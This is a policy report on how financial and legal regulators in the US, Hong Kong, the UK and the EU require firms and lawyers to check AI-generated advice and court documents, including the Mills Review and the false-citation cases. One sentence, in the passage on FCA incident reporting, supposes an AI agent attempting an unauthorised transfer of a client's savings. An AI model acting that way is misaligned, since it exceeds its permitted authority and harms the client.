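The American rules are hardest to apply when 40 clients ask about the bond fund and the chatbot words each answer a little differently. These could be 40 pieces of correspondence, or one retail communication in 40 versions. The second view is more plausible if the firm has instructed the model to make the same points each time. Similarly, FINRA treats a seminar script used with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days as a retail communication, whereas an unscripted talk needs no prior approval.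 A chatbot's instructions resemble a script, but the firm does not know the exact words the model will use. Firms also don't have to refile a template with FINRA if they only update its statistics and certain factual narrative, such as a description of market events, but an answer about a client's own plans goes beyond those changes.

A conversation with a chatbot could also be compared to interactive forum posts. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists, among the failings examiners found, not approving influencers' fixed content before they posted it and not properly supervising what they wrote in live discussions. A chat is closer to a live discussion, but the exception from prior approval is for online forums, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not clearly one.

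Correspondence is the easiest category for the firm, but the rule for it is written for letters by people. A firm that does not review all correspondence before use must train its staff in its procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow the procedures. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is probably to test it against those procedures, keep the results and read a sample of its conversations, though FINRA has not specified this. Its officials have been cautious about similar questions. Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers* reports that Amy Sochard of FINRA hesitated to give direction when asked how its 2008 guidance on ghostwritten material applies to AI-generated content.

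A firm in either place could let the chatbot answer factual questions immediately and hold back anything that looks like advice until a person has checked it. If 150 of its 2,000 daily questions were requests for advice, one reviewer spending three minutes on each could check them all in a working day. But if the filter missed 5 per cent of those requests, seven or eight clients a day would receive unchecked advice. In Hong Kong, each of those answers would fall short of the circular's standard unless the SFC had agreed to the arrangement. An American broker-dealer could argue that its system was reasonably designed, but would still have to show that each recommendation met Regulation Best Interest.

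## Financial advice in the United Kingdom and the European Union: responsibility without a separate review rule

Neither the UK nor the EU has a rule like Hong Kong's, under which a person should check AI-written investment advice before the client sees it. Both make the firm responsible for the advice and let it decide how to check it. The suitability rules are the closest to a checking duty. They require a firm to assess every personal recommendation against the client's circumstances, but software may make the assessment. A general-purpose chatbot can give much the same answer as a regulated firm, but its provider has none of these duties.

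### How British rules apply to AI advice

The FCA has chosen not to write a separate rulebook for AI. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) explains that firms have to map each use of AI onto existing rules. The main ones for a firm whose chatbot advises clients are the suitability rules, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime.

Suppose a client of a British investment firm has saved £50,000 for a deposit on a flat. She tells the firm's chatbot that she needs the money next year, and it advises her to move her savings into the firm's bond fund. This would normally be a personal recommendation, because it concerns a particular investment and appears to take account of her circumstances. The **suitability rules** then require the firm to find out about her knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses and objectives, and to recommend only what suits them. The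 firm must also give her a report explaining why the recommendation is suitable, usually before the transaction. Recommending the bond fund would break these rules even if everything the chatbot said about it were true, because the fund's price could fall just before she has to pay the deposit.

The firm has to assess suitability for every recommendation, but no rule says that a person must do it. The UK inherited from EU law the principle that automating advice does not reduce the firm's responsibility for suitability, which assumes that firms may automate advice. An ordinary program could rule out a fund for any client who needs her money within three years, without an adviser reviewing the case. If the program failed and the client lost money, she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service or sue the firm for breaking the suitability rule.

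The Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, communicate so that customers can understand, and monitor the results. Firms do most of this by testing a service before launch and then monitoring how different groups of customers fare.

A firm can monitor outcomes for groups of clients and still give some clients unsuitable advice. If a chatbot makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 200 are unsuitable, a firm that reads a random 5 per cent would expect to find about ten of them. That should be enough to reveal the problem and prompt the firm to start correcting it, as the Consumer Duty requires. But the firm would still have broken the suitability rules 200 times, and about 190 of the affected clients would not be told unless the firm went back to find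 them.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm's business. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can discipline her personally if it proves that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. A manager responsible for an advice chatbot does not have to read its answers, but she would have to show how she satisfied herself that the tests were adequate, who could withdraw the chatbot, and what she did when complaints rose. According to Mondaq, the FCA does not expect senior managers to know every technical detail of a model, but they must understand enough to challenge its use.

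| Duty | What it applies to | Must the firm assess each output? | Who must do the work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitability | Each personal recommendation | Yes | The firm, by person or by software |
| Consumer Duty | Products, communications and support for retail customers | No, but it must test where appropriate and monitor outcomes | The firm |
| Senior Managers Regime | The part of the business a manager runs | No | The manager, who must take reasonable steps |

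A careful firm may still have a person read every recommendation, because the suitability rule applies to each one, which makes a known error rate hard to justify.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

Before the FCA gave firms more detail, the industry disagreed about how much detail was needed. The trade body TheCityUK, in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, its submission to the Mills Review, asked for targeted clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers apply to particular uses of AI. Some of its members wanted illustrative, non-binding scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

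In March 2026, following a recommendation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the FCA agreed to share examples of good and poor practice, which it published on 19 October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies on consumer protection, governance and operational resilience. They are relevant to tools that a firm builds or buys, tools embedded in other software, and tools that staff use to support decisions. The examples create no new requirements, and the FCA plans to update them as the technology changes.

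One firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the firm tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it, and they found it clearer. Other firms had simply assumed that their AI outputs were clear. The test is sensible, but it shows only whether consumers understand a letter, so someone who knows the case still has to check whether the firm was right to reject the complaint.

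Another firm's chatbot uses a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable to flag people who may need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This puts human attention where it is most likely to help, but only if the chatbot recognises the signs. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes that the FCA warns against relying too heavily on language models for this without testing and safeguards.

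Most of the governance examples concern when firms set up oversight. One firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Others introduced their tools first and worked out the governance later, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. Some firms accepted their suppliers' assurances without testing them. One firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when that model was retired.

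The FCA's most direct advice on human review is that adding it does not automatically reduce risk. As Lewis Silkin explain, a firm can come to depend on manual checks that give false comfort while the faults in the model or its governance remain. The FCA contrasts a real process of challenge with a box-ticking exercise. Several of the practices it commends help to separate the two:

- the firm defines in advance when a person must step in and when she must escalate a problem
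- overseers have training and expertise, and control functions such as compliance have the authority to intervene
- the firm keeps monitoring the tool and adapts its controls as the tool changes
- if people often have to intervene, the firm considers whether to change the model or the way it uses it.

Thirty times a month, a reviewer at the investment firm might strike out the chatbot's claim that the bond fund protects capital. Her review is useful because each of those clients gets a corrected answer, and her records would look impressive. But the chatbot keeps making the same mistake, and she will eventually miss one. The firm should use her corrections to repair the chatbot, or stop it answering questions about the fund.

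### The Mills Review's five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, draws on 140 written submissions and research with consumers. It ranks uses of AI by what they leave for the human to do.

| The human's role | What the AI system does | Mills's example |
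| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Helps on demand | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products, with the user refining the comparison |
| Consultant | Leads, while the person gives guidance | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, while the person authorises key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval |
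| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits, while the person monitors | Carries out approved actions and logs them for review |

The third label, "consultant", can be confusing because it refers to the human, whom the AI system consults. Mills does not expect every use to pass through all five levels, and he thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous.

The human in this scale is sometimes an employee and sometimes the customer. If the bond fund chatbot prepares a £50,000 transfer and the client approves it, she is an approver, but she relied on a claim she had no means of judging, and no competent person has checked the advice. A firm that reports having "a human approver" should therefore say whether the approver is an employee or the customer.

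Mills expects the risks to change as the AI system does more. When people use it as a tool, the main worries are that it will be inaccurate or that they will rely on it too much. When people act as approvers, much of the risk depends on how well the firm or customer has set the permissions. When people only observe, it becomes harder to establish what the customer consented to, who is accountable and how to put things right.

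He therefore expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where it is valuable or matters to a customer. Firms might require approval before the system acts, supervise it while it works, or review only the exceptions. Selling an investment may not fully reverse the decision to buy it. The client could probably sell the fund within days, but she would not get all her money back if its price had fallen.

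Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard". It weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. Firms should decide what reviewers need to see and how they record challenges, as well as where their approval is needed. None of the firms that responded wanted to change senior managers' accountability, although many were considering how to comply as they automate more. Mills agrees that the accountability regime still applies, but expects that firms and regulators will have to work out how it operates when systems act more independently.

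### What Mills recommended and what the FCA did

The review has seven priority recommendations, which the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes as matters for its board to consider:

1. Secure and adapt the boundary of regulation.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole financial system.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks.
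4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator.
5. Lay the foundations for finance carried out by AI agents.
6. Build AI tools for the FCA's own supervision.
7. Develop a trusted public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability.

None of these would require a person to check each piece of advice. Freshfields quotes the review describing its approach as a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the existing framework. The FCA welcomed the review in July as support for relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime.

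Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller response in a speech on the day the case studies appeared. According to The Paypers, the FCA is implementing six of the recommendations at once, focusing on testing, assurance and monitoring. It plans to help investors spot scams and check information from AI tools by building on existing work, including a technology competition run by IOSCO, and will not create the public-interest service.

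The FCA intends to work with the industry, other regulators and the companies that build the most advanced models to develop a framework for AI agents. It will cover how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has delegated to it, how it carries out transactions and who is accountable. Mondaq notes that the FCA has given no further detail and suggests that the framework could be an industry standard endorsed by the FCA.

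The FCA also said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The regulator could then learn about errors that human reviewers catch, which are otherwise seldom known outside the firm. For example, if an employee stops an AI agent from making an unauthorised transfer of a client's savings, the firm might have to report the attempt as a near miss even though the client lost nothing.

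### Suitability in the European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, also requires firms to assess whether each personal recommendation suits the client. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, which supplements the directive, expressly makes firms responsible for this assessment when they give advice wholly or partly through an automated or semi-automated system. Using such a system does not reduce that responsibility.

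This rule makes a firm responsible for meeting its duty to assess clients. A firm in Paris could not defend the bond fund recommendation by showing that it had bought a reputable model, or that the model is usually right. But it could let software assess every client, provided the assessments were sound. The rule matters more because robo-advisers will not normally be high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14's human oversight requirements will seldom apply to them.

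The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, says in its suitability guidelines that firms that automate advice should test and monitor their algorithms and have the resources to review the resulting advice adequately and in good time. They should also tell clients how far people are involved and whether a client can ask to deal with one. A firm could meet these expectations while reading only a sample of recommendations after sending them, but it would still be responsible for any unsuitable advice the sample missed.

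ESMA issued a statement on AI in retail investment services on 30 May 2024. ESMA considers a firm's management body responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. It wants firms to control the information that goes into an AI system, test the results for accuracy and monitor the system in use. It also says firms should keep records of how they use AI and of related complaints.

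ESMA's statement covers public tools such as ChatGPT that employees use without their managers' knowledge. If an adviser pastes a client's details into a chatbot and sends the client the answer, that answer is the firm's advice. The firm cannot check it for errors typical of AI without knowing that AI wrote it, so the firm needs to control staff use of unapproved tools as well as approved ones. Like the FCA's case studies, the statement is guidance on existing duties and has no binding force of its own.

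### The right to ask for a person when buying online

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold to consumers at a distance, for example through a website or an app. The seller must explain the proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it fits her needs and finances. If the seller uses online tools to do this, she has the right to obtain human intervention on request before she signs. After signing, she has this right only in justified cases, which the directive does not define. Member states had to apply the national laws implementing the directive from 19 June 2026.

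The person must use the same language as the information the seller gave before the contract. If the client asked an employee whether her capital was really protected, the employee could correct the chatbot's mistake. But the directive does not require anyone to look at the earlier conversation, and a client who believes what the chatbot told her has little reason to ask. This right only lets the client have a person explain the contract, so it is narrower than the one in the Consumer Credit Directive, which lets a borrower demand a review of the lender's assessment and decision.

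It is unclear how far the right applies to investment advice. The directive's recitals mention robo-advice as an example of the online tools concerned, but where other EU legislation has its own rules on adequate explanations, those rules apply instead. A firm could argue that MiFID II's rules on information and suitability therefore replace the right. Giving clients a way to reach a person would be simpler, since ESMA expects firms to tell clients whether they can do so.

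### The chatbot outside the boundary

The client may ask a general-purpose chatbot instead of her investment firm. She may then get the same bad advice from a company that has no financial authorisation and no process for assessing suitability. No senior manager is accountable to the FCA for what the chatbot tells her, and she probably won't be able to take a complaint to the ombudsman.

Whether a tool is regulated depends on what it does, not on the technology it uses. According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that tools giving general information rather than individual recommendations are currently outside regulation altogether. This distinction is easy to apply to a website that explains what a bond fund is, but harder to apply to a chatbot that knows a client's savings, her plans and the date she needs her money. If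 the chatbot uses those details to recommend a named fund, its answer looks like an individual recommendation, and a court could conceivably decide that the provider was giving regulated advice without permission. No British court appears to have ruled on the question.

TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) points out that the legal concepts for selling insurance, such as advising and arranging, are based on a human intermediary. Without definitive guidance on AI recommendations, specialist firms have to classify themselves. An automated service might then get lighter oversight than a broker who does the same job.

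The argument for extending regulation is that people rely on these answers without knowing what protection they lack. About 26 per cent of consumers trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, according to Mills. The Paypers reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, but only 40 per cent of consumers know they have no recourse if they act on a general-purpose tool's advice. Competition may also be unfair, because authorised firms have to pay for suitability assessments, complaints and compensation, while providers of unregulated chatbots do not. Authorised firms may therefore offer a more cautious service, and customers may prefer the chatbot.

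One argument against requiring chatbot providers to be authorised is that few people get financial advice now. According to Mills, 9 per cent of consumers use traditional advice, and an estimated £300 billion is sitting in low-interest accounts. Many people without an adviser would do better with a reasonable answer from a chatbot than with none. If every provider needed authorisation, some would probably program their chatbots to refuse questions about money, and their users might turn to friends or social media. A suitability duty is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the provider would have to recognise which conversations had become advice and then collect the user's financial details.

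Industry groups are wary of change, though their case mostly concerns firms that are already regulated. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports the main conclusion of a plan drawn up with government-appointed industry champions, which is that the UK's present approach is working well and should not change. However, a good record among authorised firms is only weak evidence about unregulated companies.

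According to *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Mills urged the authorities to examine whether financial rules should cover the use of large language models. He also recommended that the risks from companies outside the FCA's supervision be reviewed within three to six months. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) treats a review of the boundary of the FCA's supervision as something the FCA will do, but Mills left that decision to the FCA. The six months end in early January 2027, and the FCA does not appear to have published a review.

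For now, the FCA is asking AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". Rathi told the committee that the boundary may eventually have to move for AI and advice, but he regards this as a question for society and Parliament. The FCA is not seeking new powers yet, and Mondaq reads the October speech as a sign that it will not recommend a change. It is unclear whether the disclaimers will stay voluntary.

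A client could learn from a disclaimer that she will have no recourse, which most consumers apparently do not know. She would still not learn that the fund can lose money, and she may well ignore a warning that appears under every answer. Extending the rules narrowly seems easier to justify than regulating chatbots generally. The extension could cover tools that recommend particular products based on a person's finances, but not explanations of how bonds or pensions work.

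Such a rule need not require providers to be fully authorised. Mondaq mentions the designated activities regime as a possible way to require disclaimers. This regime lets the FCA make rules for some activities of firms it does not authorise. If the Treasury designated a suitable activity, the FCA might also be able to require providers to test financial answers or refer some users to an authorised adviser. Providers would still have to recognise when a conversation had become personal, but they would not have to involve a qualified adviser in every chat.

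## Lawyers and courts: the duty to check what AI has drafted

English lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results, whereas British investment firms can let software assess their advice without anyone reading it. The High Court set out the lawyers' duty in June 2025, after lawyers in two cases cited judgments that did not exist. It derived the duty from existing rules on competence and honesty.

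Proposals for new rules in England treat witness evidence differently from legal argument because it is harder to check. If the factory's owner sues the customer that ended the large contract, anyone can look up the judgments the owner's barrister cites, but they can't look up what its finance manager remembers of the negotiations.

### Two sets of false citations

The first case concerned a homeless man, Mr Ayinde, who wanted Haringey council in London to house him while it reviewed a decision on his application. A pupil barrister (one in training) drafted his claim. According to the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), she cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had a duty to provide temporary housing, although the statute only gives it the power to.

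The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies. The law centre representing Mr Ayinde passed the request to the barrister, who never supplied them. She drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre's solicitor approved it, changing only "I" to "we". A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

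The court did not establish whether AI had invented these cases. The barrister denied using it for research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court thought that either she had included false citations deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

In the second case, a Mr Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. He did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 citations they put before the court were to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. One invented judgment carried the name of the judge who was dealing with the application.

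Several lawyers had a chance to notice these errors. The law centre did not normally check barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to its solicitor that a barrister might cite imaginary cases. In the Qatar case, a second lawyer saw the documents and advised against the application, but did not point out the false citations. The council's solicitor and an assistant to the judge were the ones who looked up the citations. Passing a document through several people provides little protection if each assumes that someone else has checked it.

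### A checking duty drawn from older rules

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the accuracy of that research against authoritative sources before using it in their work, whether to advise a client or to address a court. These sources include official databases of legislation and judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, just as she would if she relied on a trainee's work.

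The court pointed to existing professional codes, which require barristers and solicitors not to mislead the court, to make only properly arguable points and to provide competent work. Solicitors also remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. None of the rules the court relied on mentions AI or requires lawyers to check every citation, but it is hard to see how a lawyer could comply with them while citing cases she had never looked up.

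The result is stricter than the accountants' code, which lets an accountant decide what steps to take, if any. One reason may be that citations are easy to check. The barrister could have searched the National Archives website for free, whereas finding out whether a forecast leaves out a cancelled contract could take days.

In practice, a lawyer has to read the part of the judgment she relies on, because confirming that a case exists is not enough. In *Zzaman*, a 2025 tax appeal, a taxpayer without a lawyer used AI to write arguments that cited genuine cases which did not support his points. The tribunal suggested some precautions, such as telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure and asking it about weaknesses in the argument. The High Court doubted that these two precautions would materially reduce the risk, and called checking against an authoritative source the critical safeguard.

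Omissions are harder to deal with, as in the factory forecast. Solicitors only have to tell the court about relevant cases they know of, including unhelpful ones, so a judgment that the AI tool missed may never come up. A competent lawyer would do her own search, but proving that she searched badly is harder than proving that she cited a fictitious case.

The court was discussing legal research, so its reasoning applies less directly to AI-drafted letters and contracts. The duty of competence still applies to that work, but lawyers have more freedom to decide how closely to check it.

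### What a court can do to a lawyer who did not check

The High Court listed its powers, which range from public criticism to a referral to the police.

| Response | When it is available or likely | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public criticism | Always possible, but seldom enough on its own | Both cases |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused unnecessary costs | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre |
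| Striking out | Depends on the facts of the case | A former solicitor cited 25 non-existent cases in an appeal, and the court struck out his grounds |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court | The barrister and the solicitors in both cases |
| Contempt of court, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true | The court could have started proceedings against the barrister but chose not to |
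| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately tried to interfere with justice | Neither case |

Negligence is not enough for contempt of court, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot risks costs orders and professional discipline, but not prison. The court decided not to pursue the barrister for contempt, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but it warned that this decision was not a precedent.

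The court also told those who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to ensure lawyers comply, and said it will ask in similar hearings in future whether they did. On 17 August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued a warning notice on the misuse of AI. Mondaq's *SRA AI Warning Notice* (2026) explains that the SRA will take the notice into account in its regulatory decisions, so a firm may have to show what checks, training and supervision it had in place before a mistake. According to Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm*, the 2026 decision in *Munir* means that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI properly are likely to be referred to the SRA.

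Large firms make these mistakes too. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that a London court criticised Pinsent Masons in May 2026 over false submissions based on AI, and that the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell had acknowledged hallucinations in a court filing the month before. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a worldwide database of such cases, which held more than 500 by late 2025, many involving people without lawyers. The database can include only errors that somebody noticed, so it does not show how often lawyers fail to check.

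### The American Bar Association's sliding scale

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The committee's opinions are not binding, but state disciplinary bodies often consult them.

In the committee's view, how much a lawyer must review depends on the tool and the task. It gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest. She may also need to check less if the tool is designed for legal work or if she only wants ideas. She must not leave legal advice or negotiation to AI alone.

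The contract example allows a lawyer to replace some checking with earlier testing, as the FRC allows auditors to do. If she tests the summaries of 50 contracts chosen at random from 1,000 and finds no errors, more than 50 of the 1,000 summaries could still be wrong. That risk might be acceptable for a first look at a company's contracts, but not if one overlooked clause could stop the company's sale.

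The committee is stricter about court documents because lawyers owe courts a duty of candour. A lawyer must carefully review AI output before submitting it and correct any errors, including false citations, misleading arguments and a failure to cite controlling authority. American and English lawyers have much the same duty for these documents. Managers of American firms must also set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure lawyers and other staff comply with their professional obligations.

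Under the opinion's rules on fees, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing a tool may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. If AI makes the work much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. These rules affect the incentive to check, because an hourly client pays for a careful review, whereas under a flat fee each extra minute of checking reduces the firm's profit.

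### American orders on disclosure and certification

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing already certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries. Some American courts also ask for a separate statement about AI. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, quotes two American examples and describes others from New South Wales and Singapore. The table adds an early order from Judge Brantley Starr in Texas.

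| Court or judge | Disclosure of AI use | Certificate of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge Starr, Northern District of Texas (2023) | Not separately | Either AI will draft no part of a filing, or a human will check its language against print reports or traditional databases |
| Northern District of Texas, local rule (2024) | On the first page of a brief, with the specific parts if the judge asks | None in this rule |
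| Judge José Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2025) | The parts AI generated, the tool and how the lawyer used it | Every citation to the law or the court record is accurate |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content | If the author used AI for written submissions, all citations exist, are accurate and are relevant |
| Singapore courts | Not required in advance | The court may ask for a declaration that the user followed its guidance |

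The Texas local rule requires lawyers to disclose that they used AI, but not to say whether anyone checked the result. Under Judge Starr's order, a lawyer could promise a human check without identifying which passages came from AI. Judge Arteaga requires both disclosure and a human check. His certificate also covers references to the evidence, which an AI tool can invent or misread as easily as a judgment.

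Because judges set different rules, a lawyer with cases before five judges may need to read five orders. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate for its own cases, but dropped the idea in 2024 after many lawyers objected.

### The English proposals

The Civil Justice Council published its paper in February 2026 and its final report on 29 October. The final report contains 15 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). They will change the law only if the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the rules for civil courts, adopts them, and it does not appear to have done so yet.

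| Document | February proposal | Final recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of case, which sets out a claim or defence | No declaration if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility | The same, and the rules should make clear that a specific legal professional must be identifiable |
| Skeleton argument, which outlines the legal argument | As above | As above |
| Witness statement for trial | The lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content, even by rephrasing it | The witness declares that AI neither generated nor influenced the substantive content |
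| Witness statement for an interim or procedural step | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No declaration if a lawyer prepared and signed it |
| Expert report | The expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | The expert declares any use that generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail for others to scrutinise it |

Administrative tasks include transcription and spell checking. The Council saw no need for a statement about AI when parties search their files for documents they must disclose to each other. It noted that people test the AI tool first but need not take part in the final search, so in this part of litigation, testing the tool can already replace checking each document.

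Respondents to the Civil Justice Council's consultation on AI broadly agreed that lawyers' own drafts needed no extra rules but disagreed about witness statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI* (2026). Some concerns were about uses of AI that might not be obvious. The working group noted that many of these concerns overlapped with existing rules and considered whether statements of truth and cross-examination were already enough.

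The Council nevertheless recommended a stronger declaration than it had first proposed. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), anyone giving a witness statement would declare that "AI used in its preparation has not generated or influenced its substantive content". This would apply whether or not the witness had a lawyer.

The Civil Justice Council's recommendation on translation comes closest to requiring human validation of an output. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) reports that a professional human translator should certify the accuracy of every translation, including those made with AI. In February the Council had considered accepting machine translations if the party named the tool and the other side could check the result.

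### Why evidence differs from argument

In the factory owner's case against its customer, the finance manager's notes of a call might read, "He seemed happy to carry on, I think, but we didn't discuss dates." She asks an AI tool to turn her notes into a witness statement, and it writes, "He confirmed that the contract would continue." She reads this, thinks it sounds right and signs. The judge now has evidence of a firm promise, although her notes recorded only an uncertain impression, and she may come to remember the call as the statement describes it.

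Proofreading might not have helped, because the sentence can be checked only against the witness's memory. The English rules therefore require a witness's evidence to be in her own words where practicable. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives a similar example, in which an employee's notes about a failed software project become a polished account. It notes that checking the text for obvious errors would not show whether AI had influenced its substance.

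One objection is that solicitors have long drafted witness statements and can distort them in the same way. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear many large commercial cases, a lawyer who helps prepare a trial statement must already certify it under stricter rules. In other courts, the recommended declaration would apply if an AI tool strengthened the manager's words but not if a solicitor did. This difference has some justification, because a solicitor owes the court duties that an AI tool does not, and could face discipline for putting words in a witness's mouth.

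The word "influenced" will also be difficult to apply. The Society for Computers & Law explains that it can cover the selection, analysis and evaluation of content as well as the writing. If the manager used an AI search tool to find her old emails before making her statement, the tool helped select the emails that refreshed her memory. If the word is read broadly, she could not honestly sign the declaration, even though the court would probably prefer a witness who had read her emails.

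Experts may use AI more freely because their opinions rest on methods that others can test. If the factory owner's expert used an AI forecast to value the lost contract, the customer's expert needs to know this to challenge the figure. In a 2025 survey that the Council cites, 20 per cent of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role.

### Disclosure or responsibility

For legal argument, the Council prefers to rely on lawyers' responsibility for their work rather than on disclosure of AI use. Disclosure has some value, since a judge who knows that AI helped write an argument can have the citations checked before reading further. Having to disclose may also prompt a lawyer to check them herself.

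But AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, and the Council expects it will soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. The Council worries that disclosure would lead to more questions and delay. Naming the tool might also suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the product.

The two English cases show another weakness of disclosure requirements, which is that a lawyer may not know AI was used. The barrister denied using AI, and if she relied on AI summaries without recognising them, she would not have known to disclose it. In the Qatar case, the client used the AI tools, so his solicitor would have learned about them only by asking. A disclosure requirement might have prompted the solicitor to ask, but the existing duty to check the citations should have done so too.

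Disclosure could also penalise careful users. Two barristers might use the same research tool. One reads every case and discloses the tool, so the judge is suspicious of her argument and her opponent spends an hour questioning her methods. The other doesn't read the cases or disclose the tool, and gets less scrutiny unless someone happens to look up a case. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. The disadvantage would shrink if almost everyone disclosed their use of AI, but then judges would learn very little from the disclosure.

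Requiring a certificate that a person has checked every citation avoids most of these problems, especially if the requirement applies whether or not the lawyer used AI. A British tax tribunal required something similar in *Elden* (2026), after a skeleton argument contained inaccurate case summaries. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom*, the tribunal wanted the next skeleton argument to come with the full judgments, direct quotations from them, and confirmation that someone had checked each statement of fact, summary and reference.

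Such a certificate would also make contempt easier to prove. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot may honestly believe that a false citation is genuine, but if she certifies that she has read a case she never opened, she knows her statement is false. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each would take less than two hours, and she ought to do it anyway. The certificate might become a routine signature, and it would not reveal an omitted case, but it seems more useful than a statement that AI was used.

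The case for disclosure is stronger for litigants without a lawyer, because no professional code applies to them and they may not know how to check a citation. The Council left them out of its original inquiry, but in October it recommended urgent work on guidance for them.

### Garfield.Law and the move to sampling

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. The client uploads an invoice, and the system checks the claim, drafts letters and court documents, and can prepare the papers for trial. A formal letter threatening legal action costs £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. That would pay for three minutes of a solicitor's time at £150 an hour.

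The SRA looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest before authorising it. The safeguards include the following:

- the system cannot propose case law, so it should not produce false citations of the kind in *Ayinde*
- it takes a step only after the client approves it
- the firm supervises and monitors the work, with closer oversight at first
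- named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.

The client's approval is not human validation, because the client may not know the law. A plumber who knows whether he fitted the boiler, for example, may not know whether he has waited too long to sue. For legal questions, Garfield relies more on its design. IBA's *Future of law* reports that a rule-based system has overall control of the language model, which Garfield's co-founder Philip Young says greatly reduces hallucinations.

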